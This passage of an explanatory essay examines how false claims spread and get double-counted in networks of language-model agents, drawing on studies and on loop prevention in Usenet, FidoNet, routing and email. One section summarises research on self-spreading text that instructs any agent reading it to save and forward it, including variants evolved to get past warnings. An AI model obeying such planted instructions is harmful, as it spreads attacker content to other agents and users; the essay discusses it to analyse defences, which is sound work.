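The ranges in the last column cover three kinds of task. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star topology, yet their results differ widely, so how a framework routes and reuses messages must matter too. The wording of the claim mattered even more, so β depends on the message as well as on the agents. This makes things worse for the manufacturer, whose rumour sounded official once B put it in the company briefing.

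Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as agents build on them. This is plausible, since correcting a claim late may mean redoing all the work that relies on it. Their evidence is weak, though. They counted the rounds of work that the error had affected before anyone intervened, and found 1.0 when the correction came at step 2 and 3.9 at step 6. That count would rise with any delay, even if a late correction were as easy as an early one.

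### A filter between the agents

To stop such errors, Xie and colleagues placed a filter between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the confirmed ones go through. If a claim contradicts them, the filter returns the message to its sender for correction, along with the conflicting evidence. How the filter treats claims it can neither confirm nor contradict depends on its mode. The fast mode tags them as uncertain and forwards them, and the strict mode checks them all against outside evidence. A balanced mode checks only those from influential agents, such as the one that combines the others' work.

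The filter kept the planted error out of the final result in 89% of runs in fast mode, 93% in balanced mode and 94% in strict mode. Asking each agent to review its own messages kept it out in only 32%. The filter's figures are averages over three frameworks and three ways of presenting the claim, including the plain statement, which seldom spread the error even without the filter. In the worst combination, LangGraph in fast mode with an error presented as policy, the filter succeeded in only 58% of runs.

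With the extra checking, each usable result without the error took about 21,000 tokens in fast mode and 58,000 in strict mode, compared with 13,000 for self-review. The filter also had to block errors to be effective. When it could detect errors but not stop or return them, only 3% of runs avoided the error, about the same as with no defence.

Even the strict mode did not bring the error below the growth threshold. In LangGraph, it reduced the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04, and only 4% of agents held the error at the end. But the fitted δ was zero, so under the model, the error would keep spreading slowly in a longer run. That zero is only a rough estimate from a short run, and Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a guide for analysis, not a calibrated predictor.

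The strict mode also needs a source to check claims against. The researchers built their own knowledge base for the tests, which probably covered the planted claims better than a company's records would cover a new rumour. In the valve supplier example, the filter would most likely find no evidence for or against the claim and forward it as unverified. That would still help, because the warning would reach the database along with the claim.

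### Confidence, rounds and team size

Xie and colleagues use a single value of β for all the agents in a given setting. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, lets the probability vary with the claim and the two agents involved:

$$P = \sigma(\beta_1 c - \beta_2 D + \beta_3 S)$$

Here *c* is the sender's confidence in the claim, *D* is how far the sender and receiver disagree, and *S* reflects the influence created by their network positions. The three β values are weights, and σ converts the total into a probability. In this model, a confident claim from an influential agent can spread even to agents that partly disagree with it.

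Jamshidi had six agents discuss 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, using three models. Without interference, errors shrank slightly, with an amplification factor of 0.94 between the first round and the last. The factor rose to 1.12 when two agents inserted matching false claims and to 1.28 when one agent inserted false claims at the start. It was highest, at 1.45, when the tool that checked claims was biased towards approving false ones. A biased checker can therefore do more harm than agents that insert false claims, probably because the other agents stop doubting a claim once the checker approves it.

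More discussion also spread errors further when false claims kept entering the network. Jamshidi estimated a reproduction number, the average number of further adoptions each false claim causes. It was 0.78 with one round of discussion, 1.08 with five and 1.32 with ten. In a separate comparison, it rose from 0.89 with three agents to 1.31 with twelve. Errors grew least when agents formed a ring, more when every agent read every other agent, and most when a few hubs had many connections.

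These results fit the general picture, but the exact numbers deserve caution. Errors in the ring grew by 18%, even though its reproduction number was 0.86, at which they should die out. A steady supply of new errors, which the model allows for, might explain this. The paper also gives the reproduction number without interference as 0.34 in one place and 0.04 in another, which is harder to explain.

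To make agents less susceptible to false agreement, *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) proposes instructing each agent to settle on its own answer first, look for conflicts between that answer and the group's, and justify any change of mind. This should help mainly with questions the agent can answer from its own knowledge.

### Why spread often fails

The best evidence that agents can resist a spreading idea comes from text with instructions for each agent that reads it to save it and pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues had a language model produce many versions of such text over successive generations and kept those that spread best. The successful versions usually included a request for word-for-word copying, which prevented the drift that weakens an idea in retelling. Even so, harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones, and some models refused to take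 part.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions protected it almost completely. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to develop new versions of the ideas that would get past it, and warned agents sometimes persuaded the sender to delete the text. The same methods of spreading ideas failed on a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. On the real Moltbook, the team found several attempts to spread such ideas but no sign that any had been very successful.

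Anderson fairly reads these results as showing that the risk is currently easy to mitigate, and Papadopoulos and colleagues likewise call it real but limited. But Anderson adds that the results may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread among real agents. Resistance also varied in ways that general ability does not explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the text that asked agents to perform an action, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

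Where an agent stored the idea also made a large difference. Agents that saved it in a file that the software adds to their instructions at every start passed it on in 55% of meetings. Those that saved it in an ordinary file passed it on in 17%, mostly because they never brought it up.

Several of these protections would probably not stop an ordinary factual error. An agent can recognise text that contains an instruction to copy it, but the sentence about the valve supplier looks like any other line in a briefing. Agents with other work to do often forgot to forward the planted text, but forwarding news is agent B's job. A general warning to distrust messages might stop the rumour, but it would also make B distrust the true reports it is supposed to pass on.

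## Why does a repeated claim look like a confirmed one?

Repetition is good evidence for a claim when several sources reached it separately, but it adds almost no evidence when they all took the claim from one of them. An agent that treats copies as separate reports becomes overconfident, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

### How much one report should count

The strength of a report as evidence is its likelihood ratio: how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose that a forum post like the one agent A found appears for 40% of plants that are about to close and 10% of plants that are not. The ratio is then 4. To take the post into account, a reader multiplies the odds of the claim (the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false) by this ratio:

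$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

After seeing the post, a reader who started at even odds, 1 to 1, moves to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. But if four agents each relay the post and the reader treats each message as separate evidence, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%.

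The mistake is to use a ratio of 4 for every message. Once the reader knows about the post, the ratio for the next relay should measure how much more likely that relay is if the plant is closing than if it isn't. An agent that forwards all supplier news would have forwarded this item either way, so its relay has a ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. But if agent B phones the supplier first, and would drop the rumour after a convincing denial, B's message carries new evidence.

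Even odds are also too high a starting point for the rumour, since few plants close in any given spring. If the reader starts at odds of 1 to 50, the post alone raises the probability to about 7%, while counting four relays separately raises it to 84%. Double counting can therefore make a reader believe a claim that is probably false.

### A loop between two agents

Two agents are enough to produce this error. Suppose agent A has read the forum post and agent B knows nothing about the plant. They take turns telling each other their current odds, and each multiplies its own odds by the odds it hears.

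| | A's odds | B's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 |
| A tells B | 4 | 4 |
| B tells A | 16 | 4 |
| A tells B | 16 | 64 |
| B tells A | 1,024 | 64 |

A starts at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Written as powers of 4, its starting odds and the listener's odds after each of four messages have the exponents 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. From the third on, each exponent is the sum of the two before it, because the listener adds the speaker's exponent to its own. A reaches 94% after two messages and about 99.9% (4⁵ to 1) after four, though the only evidence is still the forum post.

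Language models don't keep odds in this way, and a real agent would probably not become so confident so fast. But the example shows why confidence gained from repetition is unjustified. If posts like this one deserve 80% confidence, one in five of the claims they support is false. After four messages, A's odds would imply an error rate of about one in a thousand, but its actual error rate would still be one in five.

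### Sensors, spies and an encyclopedia

Engineers who combine readings from radars and other sensors call this problem data incest, or sometimes rumour propagation. *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the open-source tracking program Stone Soup, gives a small example. Sensor 1 sends its data to a main computer and to a second computer, which combines them with data from sensor 2 and passes the result to the main one. The main computer receives sensor 1's data by two routes and treats them as coming from two sources, so it reports a target's position with unrealistically little uncertainty.

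The tutorial fixes this by removing the link from sensor 1 to the second computer. The main computer's stated uncertainty then rises, which could look like worse performance to someone who didn't know about the double counting. The drawback is that the second computer no longer gets sensor 1's data.

Human organisations have made the same mistake with much higher stakes. In 2002, American intelligence agencies had reports from a foreign service that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. That November, a French official told American diplomats that France also had information about such an attempt and believed it. According to a 2004 report by the US Senate intelligence committee, the United States learned in March 2003 that France had based its assessment on the same documents the Americans held. The two governments had appeared to support each other, but both were relying on those documents,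 which were forged.

A false claim on Wikipedia was once supported by a citation to a publication that had copied it from Wikipedia. In February 2009, just before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user added a false "Wilhelm" to his long list of first names. Several newspapers and the website of *Der Spiegel* copied the name. When Wikipedia's editors questioned it, someone added *Der Spiegel*'s website to the article as a source. Anyone who checked the citation would have found that a respectable publication had printed the name.

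The same news report often appears at several outlets. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. In a hand-checked sample, most of these pairs came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Journalists' rule is to require two independent sources, not just two publications. An agent that counts web search results is counting publications, so it can mistake copies of one report for independent confirmation.

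### Influence without better evidence

In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, the economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) modelled a group of people who fail to allow for repetition in what they hear, which they call persuasion bias. In their model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as on how accurate their information is. People's opinions on many separate issues also end up along a single left–right line.

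A four-agent example shows how connections create influence. One hub exchanges messages with three workers, who don't talk to each other. All four start with equally good estimates of some quantity, so a fair result would give each estimate a weight of 25%. In each round, every agent replaces its estimate with the average of its own and those it receives. After many rounds, the hub's starting estimate has a weight of 40% and each worker's has 20%, because the workers keep repeating the hub's estimate back to it as part of their own.

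Many agent systems are built around a central orchestrator. Adding more workers may not help much if everyone listens mainly to the same few agents. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified model, that when attention is narrow enough, the group's estimate is worth at most eight independent opinions, however many agents the group contains.

### Taking out what came back

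The most direct remedy is for each agent to remove a neighbour's contribution before replying to that neighbour. In the two-agent loop, B's odds of 4 came entirely from A, so B divides them by the 4 that A sent and replies with 1. This means B has nothing to add, and A stays at 80%. This is the core of belief propagation, an algorithm that Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s. Each agent tells each neighbour only what it knows from its own evidence and from its *other* neighbours.

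Belief propagation gives the exact answer when the network is a tree, meaning there is only one route between any two agents. It can fail when the network has a cycle. In the manufacturer's network, A informs B, B informs C, and C's database informs A. C has never received anything directly from A, so it has nothing to remove, and A gets its own evidence back as a new factor of 4 on every lap. Engineers still use belief propagation on some networks with cycles, for example to decode noisy transmissions, because it often gives good approximate answers. But it works poorly on a short cycle among three agents.

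The method also needs contributions that an agent can separate. If the messages are numbers, B can remove A's contribution by division, but a prose briefing mixes what B heard from A, what it heard from others and what it added itself. B can remove A's part only if it kept track of which part that was.

### Why the reports alone are not enough

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no rule can, in general, determine from the reports alone whether they are copies. For example, an agent that starts from even odds might receive two identical reports, each from a source that is right 80% of the time. The correct probability that the claim is true is 80% if the second report is a copy of the first, but about 94% if the sources are independent. A rule that uses only the two reports has to give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in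 one of them.

Similar wording is a useful clue that reports share a source, but wording alone can't show whether they do, because independent witnesses may describe an event in the same words and someone copying a report may change every word. An agent needs information about where the reports came from.

With that information, it can count distinct origins instead of messages. In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), a record that derives from no other record is its own origin, and any other record has all the origins of the records it derives from. Five summaries of one forum post therefore share one origin.

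This count can be too high. Two origins may share a source that nobody recorded, such as when two forum users heard the same canteen gossip. A missing link also creates a false origin. If B leaves out the forum post, C's entry looks as if it began with the briefing. The origins also have to be counted separately for each claim. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that two articles can share a source for one claim and have independent evidence for another.

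### A second reading of the same source

Counting each origin once can also discard evidence. If two agents read the same long financial report, the second may notice something that the first missed or misread. Its reading is weaker evidence than a separate report, but stronger than a copy of the first agent's reading.

Bara works out how much less. Suppose *m* reports are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two of them is ρ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the reports are worth

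$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones. With ρ at 0, ten reports are worth ten. With ρ at 1, they are worth one. In between, the value rises towards a ceiling of 1/ρ and can never pass it.

To test this, Bara had a small language model read memos about a fictional company and estimate its revenue from other figures. A program then combined the estimates into a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it in 94% of cases with one estimate, but in only 26% with 32 estimates from a single memo, which the program treated as independent. A program that allowed for the shared source stayed between 85% and 94%. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, both programs reached about 93%, so the shared memo caused the problem, not the number of estimates.

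The second program still fell short because it assumed that errors in repeated readings of a memo were unrelated. The same model did all the readings, and their errors had a correlation of 0.72. If the readings shared only the memo's own inaccuracy, 32 of them would be worth about 2.8 independent reports on Bara's figures. Because they also share reading errors, they are worth about 1.2.

Shared errors of this kind may help explain why so many of the OpenAI agents in July 2026 held the same false belief about their scorer. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave a code branch the same name. If 18 such agents agree on a factual claim, their agreement may likewise be due more to their shared model than to the claim being true.

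### When nobody knows the overlap

Sensor engineers often know that two estimates may share data but not how much. For this they can use covariance intersection, a method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ describe the uncertainty of two estimates, the uncertainty *P* of the combined estimate is given by

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_1^{-1} + (1-\omega) P_2^{-1}$$

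where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The inverse of an uncertainty is a measure of information. For independent estimates, ordinary fusion adds the two amounts of information in full. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead, so the same information can't count twice.

Suppose two estimates of a ship's distance each have a variance of 4. Ordinary fusion gives 2, which is right if they are independent and overconfident if they aren't. Covariance intersection gives 4, the same as either estimate alone. It is more useful when one sensor measures distance well and the other measures direction well, because the combination can then be better overall than either alone. The result is never overconfident, however much the estimates overlap, as long as neither of the originals was.

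The same idea works for claims if agents take a weighted geometric mean of their odds instead of multiplying them. Four relays at 4 to 1 then give 4 to 1. Four independent witnesses also give 4 to 1, although their combined odds should be 256 to 1. The method avoids counting shared evidence twice without knowing how much the sources overlap, but a network that used it everywhere could never become more confident through genuine confirmation. Radtke, Noack and Hanebeck (2021), in *Fully Decentralized Estimation Using Square-Root Decompositions*, describe a compromise for sensor networks with no central computer. They track the dependencies between estimates, but use a cautious bound for part of them to limit the amount of data.

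### Do language models discount copies?

The best models can combine reports almost perfectly when told how strongly the reports depend on each other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on puzzles with two sources and three reports from each. Every report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of 2,976 puzzles.

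The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave repeated reports too much weight. When three reports from one source were certain to agree, and so were worth only one report, it treated them as worth about 2.9.

Shao and colleagues found that instructing models to count each source once made the two best models worse wherever the reports were less than fully dependent. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.7 independent ones, but the instructed models counted them as one. The instruction made Haiku worse at low correlations and better at high ones. Such an instruction needs testing on the model in question before anyone adds it to a system.

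Real agents are rarely told how much their sources overlap. Metales and colleagues ran experiments closer to what an agent sees. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, which the models could not check, along with news reports from invented outlets. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with a note that they are one source | Three reports in different words |
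|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

A model that discounted copies correctly would accept about as many claims in the second and third columns as in the first. Llama and phi4 clearly did not, and the note made no significant difference to them. Both accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, so they weren't simply counting copies. Llama seems to have responded to the number of outlets, since it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet.

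Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when given the note. Its acceptance fell to zero, but learning that three reports are really one should only bring it back to 64%. When it was allowed to answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is more sensible. When the three reports used different words, the note reduced its acceptance only to 36%. This is a problem for networks of agents, which reword almost everything they relay.

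These are old or small models by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones do respond to where reports come from, although unevenly. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on stories with conflicting reports. Qwen3.5-27B responded roughly as it should. Its choices shifted by 2 percentage points when a report was repeated, by about 6 when a second speaker passed on the same report, and by 59 when the second speaker's report had a separate origin. For GPT-6 Sol, a separate origin shifted choices by 42 points in this test but by less than 1 in another that also varied the origins, so a good result in one setting doesn't guarantee one elsewhere.

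Zhang and colleagues also found that models can recognise a fact about a source without using it. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better track record 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the two sources' records did not change its choices. In two similar Qwen models, adding a written rule on how to weigh evidence raised the effect of track records by 39 and 47 points. The track records were already in the prompt, so these models had the information but did not reliably apply it without the rule.

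### Following the crowd

A count of how many agents chose something shows repetition but not where the choices came from. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to such counts in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapting Music Lab, a famous experiment with human listeners. Agents chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, and others saw no counts. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight separate populations of 720 agents that saw the counts in random order, and eight that saw the songs ranked by popularity.

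Agents made different choices when they saw the recommendation counts than when they didn't. The average difference was about nine times as large as among humans when the songs were in random order, and about four times as large when they were ranked. In the ranked populations of every model, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents that saw no counts did. If a song has 200 recommendations, most of them may therefore come from agents that followed a few early ones.

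Human listeners partly corrected themselves. In 15 of the 16 human populations, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. The agents showed no consistent improvement. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with ranked songs. The comparison with humans is only rough, because the people listened to music while the agents read lyrics. No song is the correct choice, so the experiment measures how much agents follow one another, not how often this leads them into error.

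Other studies suggest that agents can agree on an answer they would not have chosen separately. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes models that did well on a simple visual test alone but gave wrong answers when a majority of other agents did. NERDS (2026), a group at the IT University of Copenhagen, summarises research in which pairs of agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. Whole populations sometimes settled on a word that their members, asked separately, liked less than the alternative. This was not a failure, since the game rewarded agreement, but treating the shared choice as evidence of what the agents individually preferred would lead to the wrong conclusion.

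### Why more scepticism is not a cure

Two of Anthropic's experiments from August 2026 show the problem with making all agents more suspicious to keep them from believing one another too easily.

In the first test, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Four scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a set rate. The agent got no warning that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' areas overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. When the rate of lying was higher, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

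The second experiment used a "hidden profile", a task psychologists devised for human groups. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that would have changed their minds were scattered among them. They discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups that chose wrongly had enough information between them but failed to use it.

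Anthropic found that agents, like people in groups, often failed to mention what only they knew, or didn't press it once a consensus had formed. Double counting may make this worse. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. The facts they all share favour the wrong candidate by 4 to 1, and a fact known to only one agent favours the right candidate by 16 to 1. Together, the evidence favours the right candidate by 4 to 1. But if all four agents bring up the shared facts and the group counts each mention separately, those facts favour the wrong candidate by 256 to 1. Even after counting the private fact, the group favours the wrong candidate by 16 to 1 and hires them.

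Suppose a developer makes every agent trust its peers less, for instance by taking the square root of any ratio it hears. The lone agent's 16 to 1 shrinks to 4 to 1, which only balances the shared facts, and a slightly stronger discount would make the wrong candidate win. The same setting helps the agent with the scouts. If the honest reports favour the right route by 4 to 1 and a lie favours the wrong one by 16 to 1, the square root reduces the lie to 4 to 1. The setting has opposite effects because the single dissenting report is a lie in the scouts' case but contains the only fact that matters in the choice of candidate.

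Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve on one without getting worse at the other. To do so, it needs a reason to trust one source more than another, such as a scout's earlier contradictions or the knowledge that three colleagues are all repeating the same page of a file.

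## How did earlier message networks stop loops and duplicates?

Older message networks had to recognise messages that had come back, but they rarely had to check whether a message was true. They kept records of past messages, wrote each message's route into it, and limited how far it could travel. All these methods work when relays copy messages exactly, but only some still work when agents rewrite them.

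### Remembering what has arrived

Usenet, which dates from around 1980, spreads messages by flooding. Each server passes a new message to every neighbour that carries the relevant discussion group, and those neighbours do the same. Flooding needs no central computer and gets around broken links, but without a safeguard it never stops. *Standard for Interchange of USENET Messages* (Horton and Adams, 1987) gives the simplest case, in which server A sends a message to server B, B sends it back to A, and so on forever.

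Usenet used deduplication, which means recognising a message that has already arrived and not processing it again. Every message had a Message-ID, made from a unique string and the name of the computer where it entered the network. Each server kept a history file of the identifiers it had seen and discarded any message whose identifier was already in the file. Horton and Adams point out that this alone is enough to prevent loops. Servers could also offer a neighbour the identifier first and send the message only on request, but most messages were so short that sending the offer often took as many resources as sending the message.

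Usenet servers must still keep a history file. In *Netnews Architecture and Protocols*, which sets out the current rules, Allbery and Lindsey (2009) warn that a server without one might accept dozens of copies of every article (Usenet's term for a message). According to the companion standard, the Internet Engineering Task Force's *Netnews Article Format*, each server usually stores a single copy, however many neighbours offer it.

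A complete history would grow forever, so servers delete old entries. If a neighbour then offers an article whose entry was deleted, the server will accept it as new and send it round the network again. Allbery and Lindsey's solution is for servers to reject every article older than some cutoff, by convention at least seven days on Usenet. A server can then safely delete the identifiers of articles that old.

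A server must keep its record of an article for as long as its date check would accept that article. Suppose a server has a seven-day cutoff, and an article arrives on 1 May dated 2 May because the sender's clock is wrong. The date check will accept the article until 9 May. If the server deletes its record on 8 May, seven days after the article arrived, it could accept the article again during the next day. Servers that delete records by date of arrival must therefore keep them for at least 24 hours longer than the cutoff.

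The date check also fails if an article's date changes. This is a particular risk at a gateway, a program that converts messages between Usenet and another medium such as email. A gateway that stamps today's date on an old article makes it look new, so Allbery and Lindsey say gateways should preserve any date information they receive.

FidoNet, a network of hobbyists' bulletin boards that exchanged messages by telephone, had the opposite problem of deleting too much. Many of its programs recognised duplicates by a feature such as a checksum (a short number computed from part of the message). In *An improved method of duplicate message detection and prevention*, Decker (1990) objected that different messages could have the same feature, so the programs sometimes deleted new messages as duplicates. Deleting a new message is worse than letting a duplicate through, because a reader can skip a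 duplicate but will never know about the deleted message.

### Writing the route into the message

A message can also carry a record of its route. On Usenet, each server adds its name to the front of the message's Path header. A message with the path "B!A!X!Y!Z" has passed from Z through Y, X and A to B, so B needn't send it to any of the others. Horton and Adams treat this as a way to save traffic and the history file as the real protection.

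A server can write anything in the Path, so the 2009 rules add a check by the next server. That server marks whether the name at the front matches the neighbour that delivered the article, doesn't match, or wasn't checked. Each server can check only its immediate neighbour. If an old server in the middle adds no mark, readers can't rule out that the name before it was forged.

FidoNet relied more on lists inside the message. *EchoMail Specification* (Hartman, 1987) describes two of them. The SEEN-BY lines list every system that has received the message or is about to, and a system forwards the message only to neighbours missing from that list. The PATH lines list, in order, only the systems that have processed the message.

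SEEN-BY fails in a network as small as four computers. Suppose A is linked to B and C, which are both linked to D.

1. A sends a message to B and C, and lists A, B and C as having seen it.
2. B notices that D is missing from the list and sends D the message.
3. C, working from its own copy of the list, does the same.

D now has the message twice, although every computer followed the rules, because B's list can't show what C is doing at the same moment. If all four computers were linked to one another, A would have sent the message directly to the other three and listed them all, so there would have been no duplicate.

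Hartman's network relied partly on human supervision to prevent loops and duplicates. Regional coordinators kept track of who connected to whom, and only they could link regions for the larger discussions. This arrangement delivered messages to over 200 systems across the United States in less than a day, but Hartman admits that it would have collapsed if people had stopped following the rules. When duplicates appeared, the PATH lines helped to find the cause. In Hartman's example, a message passed through systems 107/6, 107/312, 107/528, 107/312 and 132/101. System 107/312 appears twice, so 107/528 must have wrongly sent the message back.

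Three years later, Decker still considered bad connections by far the most common cause of duplicates. Decker proposed that each system discard any message that already listed its own address. FidoNet couldn't use the existing PATH lines for this because they left out part of the address, so two systems could look the same. They also sat at the end of the message, where a transmission fault could cut them off, so Decker wanted a new list at the top. Address lists also added traffic. Ellermann (1996) estimated in *Reduced seen-by lines* that trimming SEEN-BY would cut FidoNet's discussion traffic by about 10%.

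Decker's rule catches a message that comes back, but it would not catch the duplicate at D in the square. One copy reached D through A and B and the other through A and C, so D's own address is in neither list. To detect the duplicate, D must either remember past messages or compare the two lists and find that both begin with A. An agent that receives the same rumour from two colleagues has the same problem.

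### Counting to infinity

Routers, which direct internet traffic, have also had a form of circular reporting. In distance-vector routing, each router tells its neighbours how many hops it needs to reach a destination, but not the route it would take. Each neighbour adds one to that number and uses the shortest route it has.

Suppose routers A, B and C are connected in a line, and the link between B and C breaks. A still announces to B that it can reach C in two hops, but the announcement doesn't indicate that this route goes through B.

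| | A's distance to C | B's distance to C |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 2 | 1 |
| B hears A's 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A hears B's 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B hears A's 4 | 4 | 5 |

The hop counts would rise forever, which engineers call counting to infinity. Meanwhile, A and B send any traffic for C back and forth. The Routing Information Protocol (RIP), a widely used distance-vector system, ends the count by treating 16 hops as unreachable, so it can't use genuine routes longer than 15 hops. Routers that exchanged updates every 30 seconds could take several minutes to reach 16.

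The standard remedy is split horizon, in which a router never announces a route to the neighbour it learned the route from. In the example, A omits C from the routes it announces to B, so B detects at once that C is unreachable. In a stricter version, split horizon with poisoned reverse, A explicitly announces to B that C is unreachable through A.

Split horizon is the routing equivalent of removing a neighbour's contribution before replying to that neighbour, and it also fails on a cycle of three. Suppose A, B and C all have links to one another and only C has a link to D. When that link breaks, C tells the others, but the notice reaches B late, so B still tells A that D is two hops away. Split horizon only stops A from repeating this to B, so A tells C. C then tells B, and the false route keeps going round the triangle with a rising hop count.

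The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) solves this by announcing the route as well as the destination. The separately run networks that make up the internet, called autonomous systems (AS), use BGP to tell one another which addresses they can reach. Rekhter explains in *BGP-4* (2006) that each network adds its own number to the front of a list, the AS_PATH, before announcing a route to another network. A router normally excludes any route whose list already contains its own network's number. If A, B and C were networks using BGP, C would find its own number in the list for A's route and ignore that route, because it had already been through C. Rekhter, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the list in their draft replacement, *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)*.

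BGP is a closer model for agents than Usenet is, because a router compares the announcements it receives, chooses a route, and issues its own announcement instead of forwarding the originals. It can also merge several routes into one, much as agent B merges several messages into a briefing. Rekhter's rules let a router keep the shared start of the merged paths and put the remaining networks in an unordered set. If one route runs through networks 10 and 20 and another through 10 and 30, the merged path is 10, {20, 30}.

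The merged path still prevents loops, because networks 20 and 30 can both find their own numbers in it. However, network 30 will reject the whole announcement, including the route through 20, which never passed through 30. Routers also count the set {20, 30} as one network when they compare path lengths, so a merged route can look shorter than it is. And nobody can tell from the set where the route began. In 2025, *Deprecation of AS_SET and AS_CONFED_SET in BGP*, by Kumari, Sriram and colleagues, banned such sets from the protocol, partly to make the origin of a route clearer.

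BGP's loop protection also depends on operators leaving it switched on. Bernat's *Crafting endless AS paths in BGP* describes a feature that weakened the check, after which two parts of a network kept passing the same route back and forth. Each part added its number to the route's list every time, so the list kept growing. One manufacturer's software crashed well before the list reached the maximum size of a BGP message.

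### Limiting how far a message travels

A hop limit is the largest number of hops a message may make before a relay drops it. The best-known example is the time-to-live (TTL) field in the Internet Protocol, which carries data packets across the internet. The sender sets this field to at most 255, commonly 64 or 128. Each router reduces it by at least one, and a router that reduces it to zero discards the packet and usually notifies the sender. The designers meant the number as a time in seconds, but in practice it counts hops. The newer version of the protocol calls it the hop limit.

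A hop limit ends a loop without detecting it. If two routers each list the other as the next hop to a destination, a packet with a TTL of 60 will cross the link between them about 60 times before a router discards it. The limit has to be high enough for the longest legitimate route, so a packet caught in a short loop can go around many times. This is acceptable for packets because each router sends on only one copy, and a few dozen wasted hops use almost no network capacity.

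In email, the count goes up instead. Each server that accepts a message adds a line beginning "Received:" at the top, and a server can refuse a message that has too many of these lines. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, the 2008 standard for sending email, recommends a threshold of at least 100. The receiving server sets the limit, so a careless sender can't choose an excessive one. But a program that writes a reply creates a new message with no "Received:" lines, so the count restarts with each reply and two programs that answer each other never reach the limit.

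A hop limit is also weak when each relay makes several copies. The number of receivers to which a relay forwards each message is its fan-out. Gnutella, a file-sharing network that appeared in 2000, flooded search requests from computer to computer with a typical TTL of 7. Suppose five computers all have links to one another, and each passes a request to everyone except the neighbour it came from. The first computer sends 4 copies, the four receivers send 3 each, and every copy produces 3 more at the next hop:

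$$4 \times (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729) = 4{,}372$$

That is 4,372 messages to tell four computers something they all knew after the first hop. Gnutella avoided this by also giving each request an identifier. A computer that recognises the identifier doesn't forward the request again, so the total falls to 16: the first 4 copies, and 12 duplicates that go no further. The TTL then serves another purpose, which is to keep a search from spreading across a network of many thousands of computers. (How well hop limits work for agents is the subject of the next section.)

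### Programs that answer email

Automatic email replies, such as out-of-office notices, are the closest precedent for agents that answer one another. If two people set up careless automatic replies, a single message between them can start an endless exchange. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, also describes a worse fault, "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which each message triggers several others, and each of those does the same. If each message triggers two more, the tenth round produces 1,024 new messages.

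Moore's rules give such an exchange several chances to stop:

- An automatic reply should carry the label "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied", and programs should not reply to messages with that label. A separate value, "auto-generated", covers messages that a program sends on a schedule.
- A program should not send the same out-of-office notice to the same person more than once in several days, with seven days as the recommended default.
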